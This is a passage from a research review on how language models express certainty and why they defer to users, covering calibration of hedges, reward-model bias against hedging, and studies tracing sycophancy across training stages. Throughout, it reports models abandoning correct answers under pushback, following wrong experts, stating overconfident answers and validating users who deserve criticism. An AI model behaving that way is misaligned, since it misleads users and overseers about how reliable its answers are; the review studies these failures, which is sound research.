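Newer models also respond to certainty words in unexpected ways. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik, 2026) compared sentences that differ only in the answer, such as "Balach Marri died in Afghanistan" and "Balach Marri died in Iran". It measured the probability a model assigned to each full sentence and converted the results into shares that add up to 100%. With only those two options, if a model assigned the first sentence three times the probability of the second, its confidence in Afghanistan would be 75%.

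They then added "possibly" or "certainly" to every version of the sentence, as in "Balach Marri certainly died in Afghanistan". A model that handles these words correctly should become less confident with "possibly" and more confident with "certainly".

Google's Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters were overconfident in both their base and instruction-tuned versions. As expected, the word "possibly" brought their confidence closer to their accuracy. But "certainly" also reduced overconfidence in the two instruction-tuned versions.

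Almost any extra word might produce the same improvement as "possibly" by making the sentence less like the ones in which the model learned the fact. Adding a neutral word in the same place would test this. Until someone rules out this explanation, the improvement is weak evidence that the models responded to "possibly" as an expression of doubt.

Percentages had smaller and less consistent effects than "possibly". Kissling and colleagues suggest that phrases like "I'm 0% confident that" may be too rare in training text for models to learn what they mean.

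Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025), in *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, used controlled stories to test whether models chose certainty words that fitted the strength of the evidence. They found that the models' performance was limited and easily disrupted.

### Whether a model's own hedges keep their meaning

In these experiments, the researchers supplied the certainty words. An assistant's readers see the hedges it produces itself, and these can be more informative. In a small follow-up on 100 questions, Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 examples with a hedge on every answer it had been unsure of. It then got 74% right when it hedged and 83% when it didn't. When they instead taught it to mark confident answers with a booster, its accuracy was about 80% with the booster and 79% without.

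A model might also give hedges its own meanings. If answers containing "perhaps" were consistently right 80% of the time, a reader could learn to treat the word as 80%, even though most people would take it to mean less. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, tested whether models are this consistent. They asked seven models to include one phrase showing their confidence in each answer, then calculated how often the answers with each phrase were right.

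The researchers compared certainty phrases with accuracy on seven sets of questions, covering subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. If "fairly certain" answers are correct about as often in one part of the medical questions as in the rest, the phrase has a stable meaning within that set. To test whether that meaning carries over, they used the accuracy of "fairly certain" answers on medical questions to predict their accuracy on law questions.

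Within a set, these predictions had an average calibration error of 8.2%, compared with 16.6% for the percentages the models gave when asked for a number. The predictions were better calibrated in six of the seven models. Across sets, their error rose to 17.7%. A hospital that had checked a model's hedges on its own kind of question could therefore get some use from them, but the results wouldn't necessarily hold for other kinds.

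The accuracy of answers given with each phrase depended mostly on how hard the questions were. On harder questions, the models tended to keep using the same phrases while getting more answers wrong. For example, "fairly certain" might go with 90% accuracy on an easy set and 60% on a hard one. A model that used the phrase consistently would use it less often on the hard set, and the answers it did use it for would still be 90% accurate.

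The order of the phrases also changed from one set of questions to another. The average similarity between two sets' rankings was only 0.21, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of this is noise, since the researchers included phrases that appeared as few as ten times, and the accuracy of such a phrase could be off by about 23 percentage points. But the average was still 0.21 when they kept only phrases that appeared at least 100 times.

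Liu and colleagues also criticise the models for rarely using any phrase whose accompanying answers were right less than 10% of the time. This is less of a fault than it sounds, because three of the seven sets consisted of yes-or-no questions, which a model can get right about half the time by guessing.

In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (May 2026), Liu and Cohan repeated the exercise with 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11 sets of questions. They compared each phrase with the model's confidence instead of its accuracy. To estimate confidence, they had the model answer each question several more times and counted how many of the new answers didn't contradict the original. A model that kept repeating the same mistake would therefore count as confident.

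The table shows five of the models. The errors are average differences, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the confidence that normally accompanied a phrase and the model's confidence in particular sentences. The last two columns show how consistent the ranking of phrases was from one set to another.

| Model | Error within a set | Error across sets | Order, including unhedged answers | Order, hedges only |
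|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

Again, the meanings were more stable within a set than across sets. The order looks much better than in the 2025 study, but only when unhedged answers are included. Most of these models distinguish fairly consistently between hedging and not hedging, but much less consistently between, say, "probably" and "possibly".

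Newer models aren't clearly better at this. GPT-5's error rose from 0.11 within a set to 0.26 across sets. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose only from 0.08 to 0.12, partly because its phrases all went with similar levels of confidence.

When a current model hedges without being asked, it is reasonable to check the answer, but which hedge it uses is a poor guide to how wrong the answer is likely to be.

### How preference training discourages hedges

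Certainty words partly tracked accuracy in the nine models that Zhou and colleagues tested in 2023 for *Relying on the Unreliable*. When the models answered multiple-choice questions with an ordinary prompt, they rarely used boosters (words that express certainty) or hedges (words that express doubt). When they were asked to express their certainty, 24% of replies contained a booster and 15% to 20% contained a hedge, depending on whether the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. Across all the prompts, answers with boosters were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, where guessing would give 25%.

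The researchers compared three versions of GPT-3 to find out where this pattern came from. The base model and the version with supervised fine-tuning used more hedges than boosters, but the version trained on human feedback used more boosters. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat models, although the chat models had gone through both kinds of training.

In four datasets of paired replies, where one reply in each pair is marked as better, hedges appeared in 5.02% of the rejected replies and 4.47% of the preferred ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected replies, at 2.95% against 2.72%. The raters apparently didn't favour emphatic certainty, but they tended to prefer plain replies to hedged ones.

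These differences are small, and they don't show that hedging caused the rejections. Writers hedge more when they know less, so hedged replies may have been worse in other ways. The counts also combine different kinds of hedge, and raters may mind "I'm not sure" more than a probability, as the participants in Gaertig and Simmons's experiments did.

Even a slight preference can have a large effect, because developers use the ratings to train a reward model, which then scores replies in place of a person. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, give the usual loss for a prompt $x$ with a preferred reply $y_c$ and a rejected reply $y_r$:

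$$L=-\log\sigma\bigl(R(x,y_c)-R(x,y_r)\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the score, and $\sigma$ turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a rater prefers the first reply. Suppose raters choose a plain reply over an equally good hedged one 55% of the time. The reward model fits these choices best when it scores the plain reply higher by $\ln(0.55/0.45)$, or about 0.2.

The assistant is then trained to earn high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. If the penalty has strength $\beta$, the best trade-off multiplies the odds of a plain reply by $e^{0.2/\beta}$. With $\beta=0.1$, that is about 7.4, so an assistant that used to hedge half its replies would hedge 12% of them. These numbers are made up, but they show how a 55% preference for plain replies among raters could lead the assistant to give them 88% of the time.

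The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested had a much stronger preference than that. They gave it questions about capitals with only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's". Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, boosters 0.82 and hedges −1.86. The openings contained no answer, so accuracy can't explain the difference. On these scores, an assistant would earn the most reward by stating its answer flatly, as the radio guest did.

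Leng and colleagues found a similar bias towards confidence when it was stated as a number. They added a line such as "Confidence: 9" to replies in a standard test of reward models. When two copies of a reply differed only in this number, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher one, whether the reply was good or bad. Assistants also gave mostly high numbers after preference training, but used more of the scale before it.

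The researchers tried two corrections, neither of which needs to know the right answers. One trains the reward model further, so that it scores a good reply higher with a high confidence number and a bad reply higher with a low one. The other leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during the assistant's training:

$$r=\hat r+w\,(\hat r-\Delta)\,(s-0.5)$$

In this formula, $\hat r$ is the score of the reply without its confidence number, $\Delta$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is set to 2. Stating 90% confidence adds 0.8 points if the reply scores one point above the average and subtracts 0.8 if it scores one point below.

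Both methods reduced calibration error compared with ordinary preference training, with similar or better accuracy. On school mathematics problems, the first method cut the calibration error of a Llama 3 model by 6.4 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.7. Asking for confidence numbers during training without correcting the reward model worked less well, which suggests that the reward model's bias was part of the problem.

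In the second formula, however, the bonus rises or falls linearly with $s$, so an assistant gets the largest bonus by stating 100% if its expected score is even slightly above average, and 0% if it is below average. A middle value such as 60% is never the best choice, so the improvement in calibration must come from something other than a reward for accurate middle values. Both methods also treat a high-scoring reply as correct. And since they work on numbers, they may not change how often an assistant writes "I think".

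Later training doesn't always worsen the calibration of stated confidence. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) tested 23 base and instruction-tuned models from five families in seven languages. Instruction tuning worsened the calibration of internal measures, such as token probabilities, but improved the calibration of hedges and stated percentages. Proskurina and colleagues found a similar improvement for percentages in most of their comparisons. Both studies used finished instruction-tuned models, so they can't separate the effects of preference training from supervised fine-tuning.

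Zhou and colleagues suggest adding podcasts, news transcripts and conversations between peers to training data, to give models more ways to express uncertainty. This might help if a model has too few ways to hedge. But it wouldn't teach the model which of its answers to hedge, and a reward model that penalises hedges could undo the benefit. Fine-tuning aimed directly at hedging may work better.

### How people respond to hedges and boosters

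The effect of a certainty word also depends on who reads it. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment with obscure capitals, people usually looked up hedged answers. The researchers then ran a longer version of the game, in which people played 50 rounds and learned after each one whether they had made the right choice. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored nothing.

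When the imaginary AI system hedged only its wrong answers, players soon learned to trust its wording and made the right choice 97% of the time. A second group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds. The wording was reliable again in the remaining 30 rounds, but these players made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group saw five correct answers with hedges instead, and recovered to 98%.

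A few confident mistakes did more lasting harm than the same number of unnecessary hedges. Players who saw the confident mistakes also became slightly more willing to rely on hedged answers, perhaps because the wording no longer seemed to mean much. Each group had only 25 people. Real users also seldom find out immediately whether an answer was correct, so they may take longer to learn when to trust an assistant.

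Models express certainty differently in different languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on about 7,500 questions in each of five languages, giving them examples of how to express certainty. The models broadly followed the norms linguists have described for each language. For GPT-4o, 59% of the expressions in Japanese were weak ones like "I think", while 80% of those in Mandarin were strong.

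The reader study had 45 participants for each of three language pairs: English with French, German or Japanese. Each person saw the openings of answers in both languages and chose whether to rely on them. Because the same people judged both languages, the differences can't come simply from one country having more trusting people.

The table gives the results for strong expressions. The last column, the product of the other two, estimates how often a reader would accept a wrong answer when GPT-4o sounds certain.

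| Language | GPT-4o wrong when it sounds certain | Readers rely on it | Readers accept a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.3% | 66.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 16.0% | 54.5% | 8.7% |
| German | 15.4% | 61.9% | 9.5% |
| Japanese | 14.9% | 78.9% | 11.7% |

Japanese has the highest figure, but the table covers only answers that sound certain, and GPT-4o gave fewer of those in Japanese. The figure therefore doesn't show that GPT-4o misleads Japanese readers most often overall. However, the bilingual readers also relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, which cancels some of the protection the extra hedges might have given.

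Rathi and colleagues attribute this to how often speakers hedge. If speakers of a language hedge routinely, even when they are sure, a hedge gives the listener little reason to doubt them. Bayes' rule shows how large the difference between languages can be. Suppose speakers of two languages are sure of half of what they say.

| | Hedge when sure | Hedge when unsure | Chance that a speaker who hedges is sure |
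|---|---|---|---|
| Language where hedges are rare | 10% | 80% | 11% |
| Language where hedges are routine | 60% | 90% | 40% |

In the first language, a listener who knows these habits should take "I think" as a warning that the speaker may be wrong; in the second, it is almost a formality.

Terranova and colleagues had native speakers of seven languages, seven to ten per language, read 80 answers with expressions of confidence. For each answer, the readers marked the lowest and highest chance of being right that the AI seemed to give it. The expressions were vague even within one language. The average range ran from 39% to 61% in English, from 47% to 69% in Italian and from 34% to 60% in Japanese.

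The languages differed most at the extremes. Italian and Hindi speakers gave the most doubtful expressions higher values than other groups did, while Japanese speakers gave the most certain expressions lower values. GPT-5 mini wrote the expressions separately in each language, so some of the difference may come from the phrases themselves rather than from how people read them.

The Japanese results seem to conflict because the two studies measured different things. In one, readers relied more on confident answers, and in the other, they took such answers as less confident. Someone can think an AI system sounds only 80% sure and still rely on it, particularly if they are used to people understating what they know.

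The same reasoning should apply to registers within a language, though these studies didn't test it. Friends on the phone hedge often, partly out of politeness, so they have learned to discount each other's hedges. If an assistant learned those hedges and used them in replies that otherwise read like a reference book, readers might take them as real doubt and look up answers that were already correct.

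## Where deference comes from

Researchers disagree about which stage of training makes assistants give in to users. They usually suspect preference training, because a model that earns high ratings by pleasing people may learn to agree with them. In late 2026, two groups tested this explanation by measuring the behaviour in open models after each stage. Both found that much of it was present before preference training began, but they reached nearly opposite conclusions about base models.

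### Why preference training gets the blame

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) traces the usual explanation for sycophancy largely to *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023). The 2023 study found sycophancy in all five assistants it tested, across four kinds of task. In Anthropic's published preference data, whether a reply matched the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose. Both people and the preference models trained on their choices sometimes picked a well-written sycophantic reply over a correct one.

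*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), by Itai Shapira and colleagues, adds a formal argument that training against a learned reward can magnify a bias in the ratings, much as it can magnify a slight dislike of hedges. Some proposed remedies build on this explanation by subtracting a penalty for sycophancy from the reward.

Studies disagree on whether base models are deferential before fine-tuning. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Ethan Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback neither added to this tendency nor removed it. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) saw the same tendency in the larger base versions of Google's PaLM, though instruction tuning strengthened it. But the blogger nostalgebraist (2023) reran one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's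 base models and found little or no sycophancy.

### Separating influence from firmness

Yao and colleagues argue that some of this conflict comes from counting changed answers. A model may keep its answer because it gave the user's suggestion little weight, or because its initial confidence was so high that even a strong suggestion didn't change the answer.

To tell these apart, the researchers tested 13 versions of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. These came from five lineages (OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral), each with a base model and at least one post-trained version. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model. The multiple-choice questions came from four collections, including 1,140 from MMLU, an exam that covers 57 subjects. The researchers gave the models each question alone and then again after sentences such as "I think the answer is B", and measured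 the probability of each answer letter.

Say the model's own answer is $a$ and the suggestion names $x$. The gap is the lead of $a$ over $x$ in log-odds, and the push is how much of that lead the suggestion removes:

$$\text{gap}_0=\log\frac{p_0(a)}{p_0(x)},\qquad \text{gap}_s=\log\frac{p_s(a)}{p_s(x)},\qquad \text{push}=\text{gap}_0-\text{gap}_s$$

$p_0$ is a probability without the suggestion, and $p_s$ is a probability with it. A flip happens when $x$ becomes the model's top answer, which requires a push at least as large as the original gap.

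Suppose a base model and an assistant both choose Nouakchott as the capital of Mauritania, and the user's suggestion of Nouadhibou puts equal pressure on both models to change their answer.

| | Nouakchott at first | Nouadhibou at first | Gap at first | Push | Gap afterwards | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.00 | −0.90 | Yes |
| Assistant | 0.96 | 0.02 | 3.87 | 2.00 | 1.87 | No |

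The suggestion had the same weight in both models, but only the base model changed its answer. Someone who counted only changed answers would wrongly conclude that post-training had made the model more independent.

In the real models, post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over the runner-up by 2 to 20, depending on the lineage and the questions, while accuracy on MMLU changed by only a few points. How far "I think the answer is B" shifted a model toward B varied much less than the leads did. When a suggestion came before the question, finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models, even though they gave the suggestion no less weight.

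Firmness also makes wrong answers harder to correct. When a user correctly says "I think the answer is B", the margin in favor of the wrong answer is larger in a finished model than in its base version.

### Who makes the claim, and in what tone

Yao and colleagues also varied the speaker and the wording, and ranked the sentences by how far they pushed a model away from a correct answer. Base models already showed such a ranking. A professor who specialised in the topic pushed them about one logit (one unit of log-odds) further than a stranger who was almost always wrong, which made the odds of the wrong answer about 2.7 times as high.

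Across ten pairs of sentences and four sets of questions, the sentence that influenced the base model more also influenced the finished model more in 196 of 200 cases. Post-training had a greater effect on the size of the differences. The differences between sources were several times larger in the finished OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral models than in their base models, but changed little in the Llama 3.1 and Tülu 3 models.

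Much of the shift towards a named answer occurred even when nobody claimed it was right. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, and in some models all of it. Even the stranger who was almost always wrong moved models towards the answer they named, though a sensible listener would have moved away from it. In base models, the stranger had about the same effect as the sentence that only mentioned an option. A study that didn't compare speakers with a bare mention would overestimate how much models trust a speaker.

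Tone also mattered, but in opposite directions for users and third parties. On MMLU, a user who wrote "I insist the answer is B" swayed models more than one who wrote that it might be B. A professor or a stranger who "insisted" swayed them less than one who "said" the same thing. This may be because writers tend to use "insisted" when somebody disputes the claim, as in "The minister insisted that the figures were correct", though the study didn't test this explanation. A model trained on a lot of news could learn to treat the word as a sign of doubt.

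The ranking also depends on the model's role. In plain text, the OLMo 2 base model gave the user more weight than the professor. When the researchers labelled the speakers as a user and an assistant, it gave the professor more weight. Larger models also leaned further towards the professor. The user had an advantage of 0.5 logits in the smallest Qwen2.5 base model and a disadvantage of 0.5 logits in the largest.

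### How much a title counts

Other studies have measured deference to experts in more detail, though only in post-trained models. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, told four such models that a group of friends, experts or other language models had all given the same answer to a yes-or-no question. The group was right half the time, at random. When nine experts were wrong about a reading passage, the models followed them 36.5% of the time, compared with 16% for nine language models and about the same for nine friends.

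The researchers also showed the models one person and one language model that disagreed. The models seldom changed their first answer, but when they did on the reading questions, 91% of the changes were towards the person's answer if the person was an expert and only 40% if the person was a friend. An expert on the radio would therefore have much more influence than a friend on the phone, even if both gave the same answer in the same words.

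Following experts can be reasonable even when they turn out to be wrong. Nine wrong experts shifted one Llama model's log-odds by 8.0 towards their answer, while nine wrong friends shifted them by 2.3. If everyone answered independently, and each expert was right 80% of the time and each friend 60%, the correct shifts under Bayes' rule would be $9\ln 4\approx 12.5$ for the experts and $9\ln 1.5\approx 3.6$ for the friends. By that standard, the model gave both groups too little weight. The correct shift would be smaller for real experts, because they learn from the same sources. Even so, how often a model follows wrong experts doesn't by itself show that it defers too much.

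A model's stated trust can also differ from its behavior. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models gave human experts higher trust ratings than algorithms, but bet on the algorithm more often after seeing how each had performed.

In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested endorsements from people at four levels of expertise in medicine, law and mathematics. After each exam question, they added a line in which someone, such as a third-year medical student, endorsed one of the answers. Without an endorsement, a small DeepSeek reasoning model got 54.3% of one set of medical questions right.

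| Endorser | Change in accuracy when the endorser is wrong | Change when the endorser is right |
|---|---|---|
| First-year medical student | −1.9 points | −12.7 points |
| Third-year medical student | −3.3 points | −4.9 points |
| Chief medical resident | −9.3 points | +11.6 points |
| Board-certified physician | −35.6 points | +38.1 points |

A physician who endorsed a wrong answer also made the model more confident, so it was most confident when it was least accurate. Most of the 11 models showed a similar gradient, but some results are odd. Students lowered this model's accuracy even when they endorsed the right answer. Qwen2.5 14B gained 18 points on the same questions when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer.

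The method may explain some of these oddities. Mammen and colleagues read the answer from the model's letter probabilities without letting it reason first, and several models scored close to chance before any endorsement. Adding an endorsement might have changed how the models handled the format as well as which sources they deferred to. The test also doesn't show whether reasoning would protect a model. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, found that the signal for the correct answer weakened in a late layer of three models as the endorser's status rose, and that written reasoning only partly restored it.

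In one experiment on register, Mammen and colleagues wrote correct answers to about 90 questions in the style of each level of expertise, without naming a speaker. The expert style defined *mens rea* as "the requisite mental state or criminal intent" for an offence, while the lay style called it "basically just a fancy way of saying" that someone meant to do it. The researchers averaged the model's internal activity over each style and took the difference, which gave them a pattern for sounding like an expert.

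They then returned to the exam questions with the physician's wrong endorsements. Subtracting the pattern from the model's activity partly restored accuracy, and adding it made the model trust low-status people more. This suggests that models represent an expert's way of talking and an expert's title in overlapping ways. The evidence is preliminary, because the two styles also differed in technical detail and confidence, and the paper reports no comparison with a random pattern of the same size.

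*When Truth Is Overridden* (2025) came to a different conclusion about titles. A user's claimed expertise made almost no difference, while opinions in the first person ("I believe") swayed models more than the same opinions in the third person. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because the expertise in that study belonged to the user, and models may already give users so much weight that a title adds little.

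Deference also depends on where a claim appears. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) found that five models deferred to an authority's wrong claim up to 9.9 percentage points more often when it came after the question than when it came before.

### Objections after the model has answered

Base models therefore defer to claims in the question. Yao and colleagues found a different pattern for capitulation. After a model had answered, they replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer. They sorted the questions into five groups by how firmly the model had held its answer.

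Base models gave up 20% or fewer of their correct answers in nearly every group, and almost none of their highest-confidence ones. Finished models gave up more than half of their low-confidence correct answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. These results exclude the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter.

The models were already deferential after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 lineage, the fine-tuned version gave in more than any other, and preference training reduced this. But in OLMo 2, the model gave in more after each stage that followed fine-tuning. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that preference training is the main cause.

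Naming another answer had a much larger effect. Post-trained models switched to the wrong answer on 12% to 52% of the questions they had got right when "I think the answer is B" came before the question, and on 61% to 100% when it came as a reply to their answer. Every post-trained version of OLMo 2 gave up all of its firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up its loosely held answers first.

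Two models were exceptions. The Llama 3.1 base model changed its answer on about half the questions, regardless of how firmly it had held that answer, so this kind of compliance doesn't always require post-training. The post-trained Qwen2.5 gave in almost every time on the answers it held least firmly, but only about a quarter of the time on those it held most firmly, where it resisted more than its base model did. Post-training can evidently produce a model that defers less when it is more certain.

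These results come from small models that answered with a single letter and faced one objection. Models that reason before answering or explain their answers may behave differently.

### Three tests at every stage

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used longer answers and a wider range of behaviour. It tested SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers have released versions from each stage of training and most of the data.

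The first test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer to a math or medical question because of a rebuttal. The second measured how often it sided with a user's opinions on politics, philosophy or language research. The third covered social sycophancy, such as comforting users who deserve criticism or accepting a doubtful premise. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic responses.

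| Test | Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttals | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| Rebuttals | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| Rebuttals | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
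| Social | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| Social | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| Social | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Social sycophancy had risen sharply by the end of supervised fine-tuning. When users asked for advice, the fine-tuned models offered emotional validation in 65% to 84% of their replies, compared with 19% of people's replies to the same kind of request. The base models' social scores are less reliable because fewer than half of their replies were coherent enough to count.

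OLMo 3's largest increase on opinions, 11.7 points, came from the last stage, a round of reinforcement learning that followed preference training.

The rebuttal scores seem to show that fine-tuning makes models less sycophantic, but the two subjects moved in different directions.

| Model | Mathematics, base | Mathematics, fine-tuned | Medicine, base | Medicine, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
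| SmolLM3 3B | 65.6% | 37.0% | 66.1% | 86.0% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 76.8% | 46.9% | 84.1% | 86.7% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 54.6% | 27.6% | 61.2% | 79.6% |

The whole improvement came from mathematics, where a fine-tuned model can often recalculate the answer. On medical questions, SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 gave in much more often after fine-tuning, and OLMo 3 gave in about as often as before.

### Why the two studies disagree about base models

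Both studies tested the Llama 3.1 8B base model, since Tülu 3 starts from it. Yang and colleagues found that it gave up correct answers after 59% of rebuttals, while Yao and colleagues found that it mostly kept its answers after a bare objection.

The objections themselves probably explain most of the difference. Every rebuttal in Yang's study named a wrong answer, and many added a claim of expertise, an invented argument or a fake journal article. When Yao's team named a wrong answer, the same base model switched answers about half the time, close to the 59% in Yang's study.

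Half of Yang's rebuttals appeared in a fresh prompt before the question, rather than in reply to the model's answer, so they tested deference to a claim and not capitulation. Base models already defer to claims, so combining the two measures raises their score.

The prompt format may have raised it further. When a rebuttal followed an answer, Yang's prompt for base models ended with "Revised Answer:". A base model continues the document it is given, and a document with that heading usually goes on to give a different answer. Yao's study put the objection in an ordinary chat format instead.

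Yang's team also counted any change from a right answer to a wrong one. A base model that solves a mathematics problem only some of the time could get it wrong on a second attempt for reasons unrelated to the user. Yao's team included a neutral follow-up, "Please give your final answer", for comparison, but Yang's team describes no such control.

These differences reconcile most of the results, but not all earlier findings. Yao and colleagues cite Rifo Genadi and colleagues (2026), who found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters gave up about half their answers after a bare challenge. They also cite Prakhar Gupta and colleagues (2026), who concluded that base models "barely cave".

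The two studies largely agree on the later stages. Preference training made Tülu 3 give in less in both studies, while the OLMo models gave in more as post-training went on. But *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* found that sycophantic agreement more than doubled in an Olmo 3 model after preference training, so the effect evidently depends on the test and the training recipe.

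Preference training may also cause deference indirectly. Yang and colleagues point out that leading commercial models wrote much of the fine-tuning data, and those models had already been through preference training. If they had learned to please raters, a new model could learn to do the same by imitating their replies, before its own preference training began.

### Which training data looks sycophantic

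To find out which data might be responsible, Yang and colleagues looked for a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing. They took 450 questions in which a user described their views and asked the model to choose between two options. For each question, they compared the model's activity when it chose the user's side with its activity when it chose the other. The average difference, scaled to length one, is the sycophancy direction $\hat v$. A training example $x$ then gets the score

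$$s(x)=(\bar a(x)-\mu)\cdot\hat v$$

where $\bar a(x)$ is the model's average activity while it processes the text and $\mu$ is the average over all the training data. A positive score means that the example activates the direction more than a typical piece of training text does.

Fine-tuning and preference data had similar average scores in SmolLM3. Preference data scored slightly higher in OLMo 3 and lower in Tülu 3. But the models were trained on 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference pairs, and each model's four highest-scoring datasets all came from fine-tuning. The preferred replies still scored higher than the rejected ones in all three families, which gives the usual explanation some support.

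The highest-scoring datasets raise doubts about what the scores measure. OLMo 3's was a set of school mathematics problems about invented people, including one in which a farmer called Mr Johnson weighs his cows. SmolLM3's was a set of summaries, such as one of an email in which Michael is pleased with a project. Neither dataset contains flattery, but Yang and colleagues note that high-scoring data tends to contain named people and cheerful words, so the direction may partly track those features.

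Other checks gave mixed results. Adding the direction to a model's activity made SmolLM3 and Tülu 3 clearly more sycophantic, but it hardly affected OLMo 3 at the layer used for scoring. For Tülu 3, the dataset rankings from the base model's scores and the final model's scores were not significantly correlated.

The scores of the conversational datasets are still interesting despite those reservations. Scores are comparable only within a model, so the last column gives the average for that model's fine-tuning data.

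| Dataset | Model | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday conversations, written by a model | SmolLM3 | +0.024 | +0.025 |
| WildChat, real users' chats with ChatGPT | OLMo 3 | +0.041 | +0.052 |
| WildChat | Tülu 3 | +0.008 | +0.014 |
| No Robots, examples written by people | Tülu 3 | −0.012 | +0.014 |
| OpenAssistant, conversations written by volunteers | OLMo 3 | −0.016 | +0.052 |
| OpenAssistant | Tülu 3 | −0.020 | +0.014 |

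None of these datasets scored above average, and those written by people scored lowest. Replies from Reddit, which weren't part of the training data, scored lower still. Yang and colleagues warn that human writing may score lower just because its style differs from a model's. Even so, the table gives no reason to think that ordinary people's conversation is an especially rich source of sycophancy. Yang and colleagues didn't score interviews or other broadcast dialogue.

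### Whether raters really prefer agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined the human ratings directly, using a language model to judge how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Their data included the Anthropic collection, votes from the website Chatbot Arena, and Community Alignment, a set of ratings from five countries.

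| Ratings | Preferred reply agrees more | Equal | Preferred reply agrees less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was weak, and often strongest where agreement was appropriate. Chatbot Arena was an exception, since the more agreeable reply had an advantage of 23.4 percentage points there on moral claims that the judge considered invalid. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply had a disadvantage of 2.3 points on such claims. One group of raters may therefore not share another group's preferences.

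When one of the two replies in Anthropic's data was more agreeable, people chose it about 59% of the time. Training could amplify even this weak preference, as it could with hedges, but the small changes that Yang's team measured suggest little amplification in their three models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train a model on the ratings, so their work doesn't show how much of the preference a model would learn.

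Researchers trained a small Llama model using another model's ratings. One set of grading instructions emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony, and a matching set emphasised the opposite values. Training with the first set led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of replies, compared with 36.9% for the second. The researchers had chosen values that seemed likely to encourage agreement, and values picked at random had mixed effects. Instructions to favour kind replies can reward giving in even when they don't mention it, and fine-tuning on warmer replies may have a similar effect.

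### What this suggests about expert-led and everyday dialogue

None of these studies compared broadcast dialogue with everyday conversation, so any conclusion about the two is an inference.

The choice of fine-tuning dialogues probably won't create or remove a model's deference to titles. Base models already show it, and they could have learned it from almost any text in which experts tend to be right. Interviews may strengthen it, because interviewers introduce guests by title and give them room to explain, but news reports and textbooks may strengthen it too.

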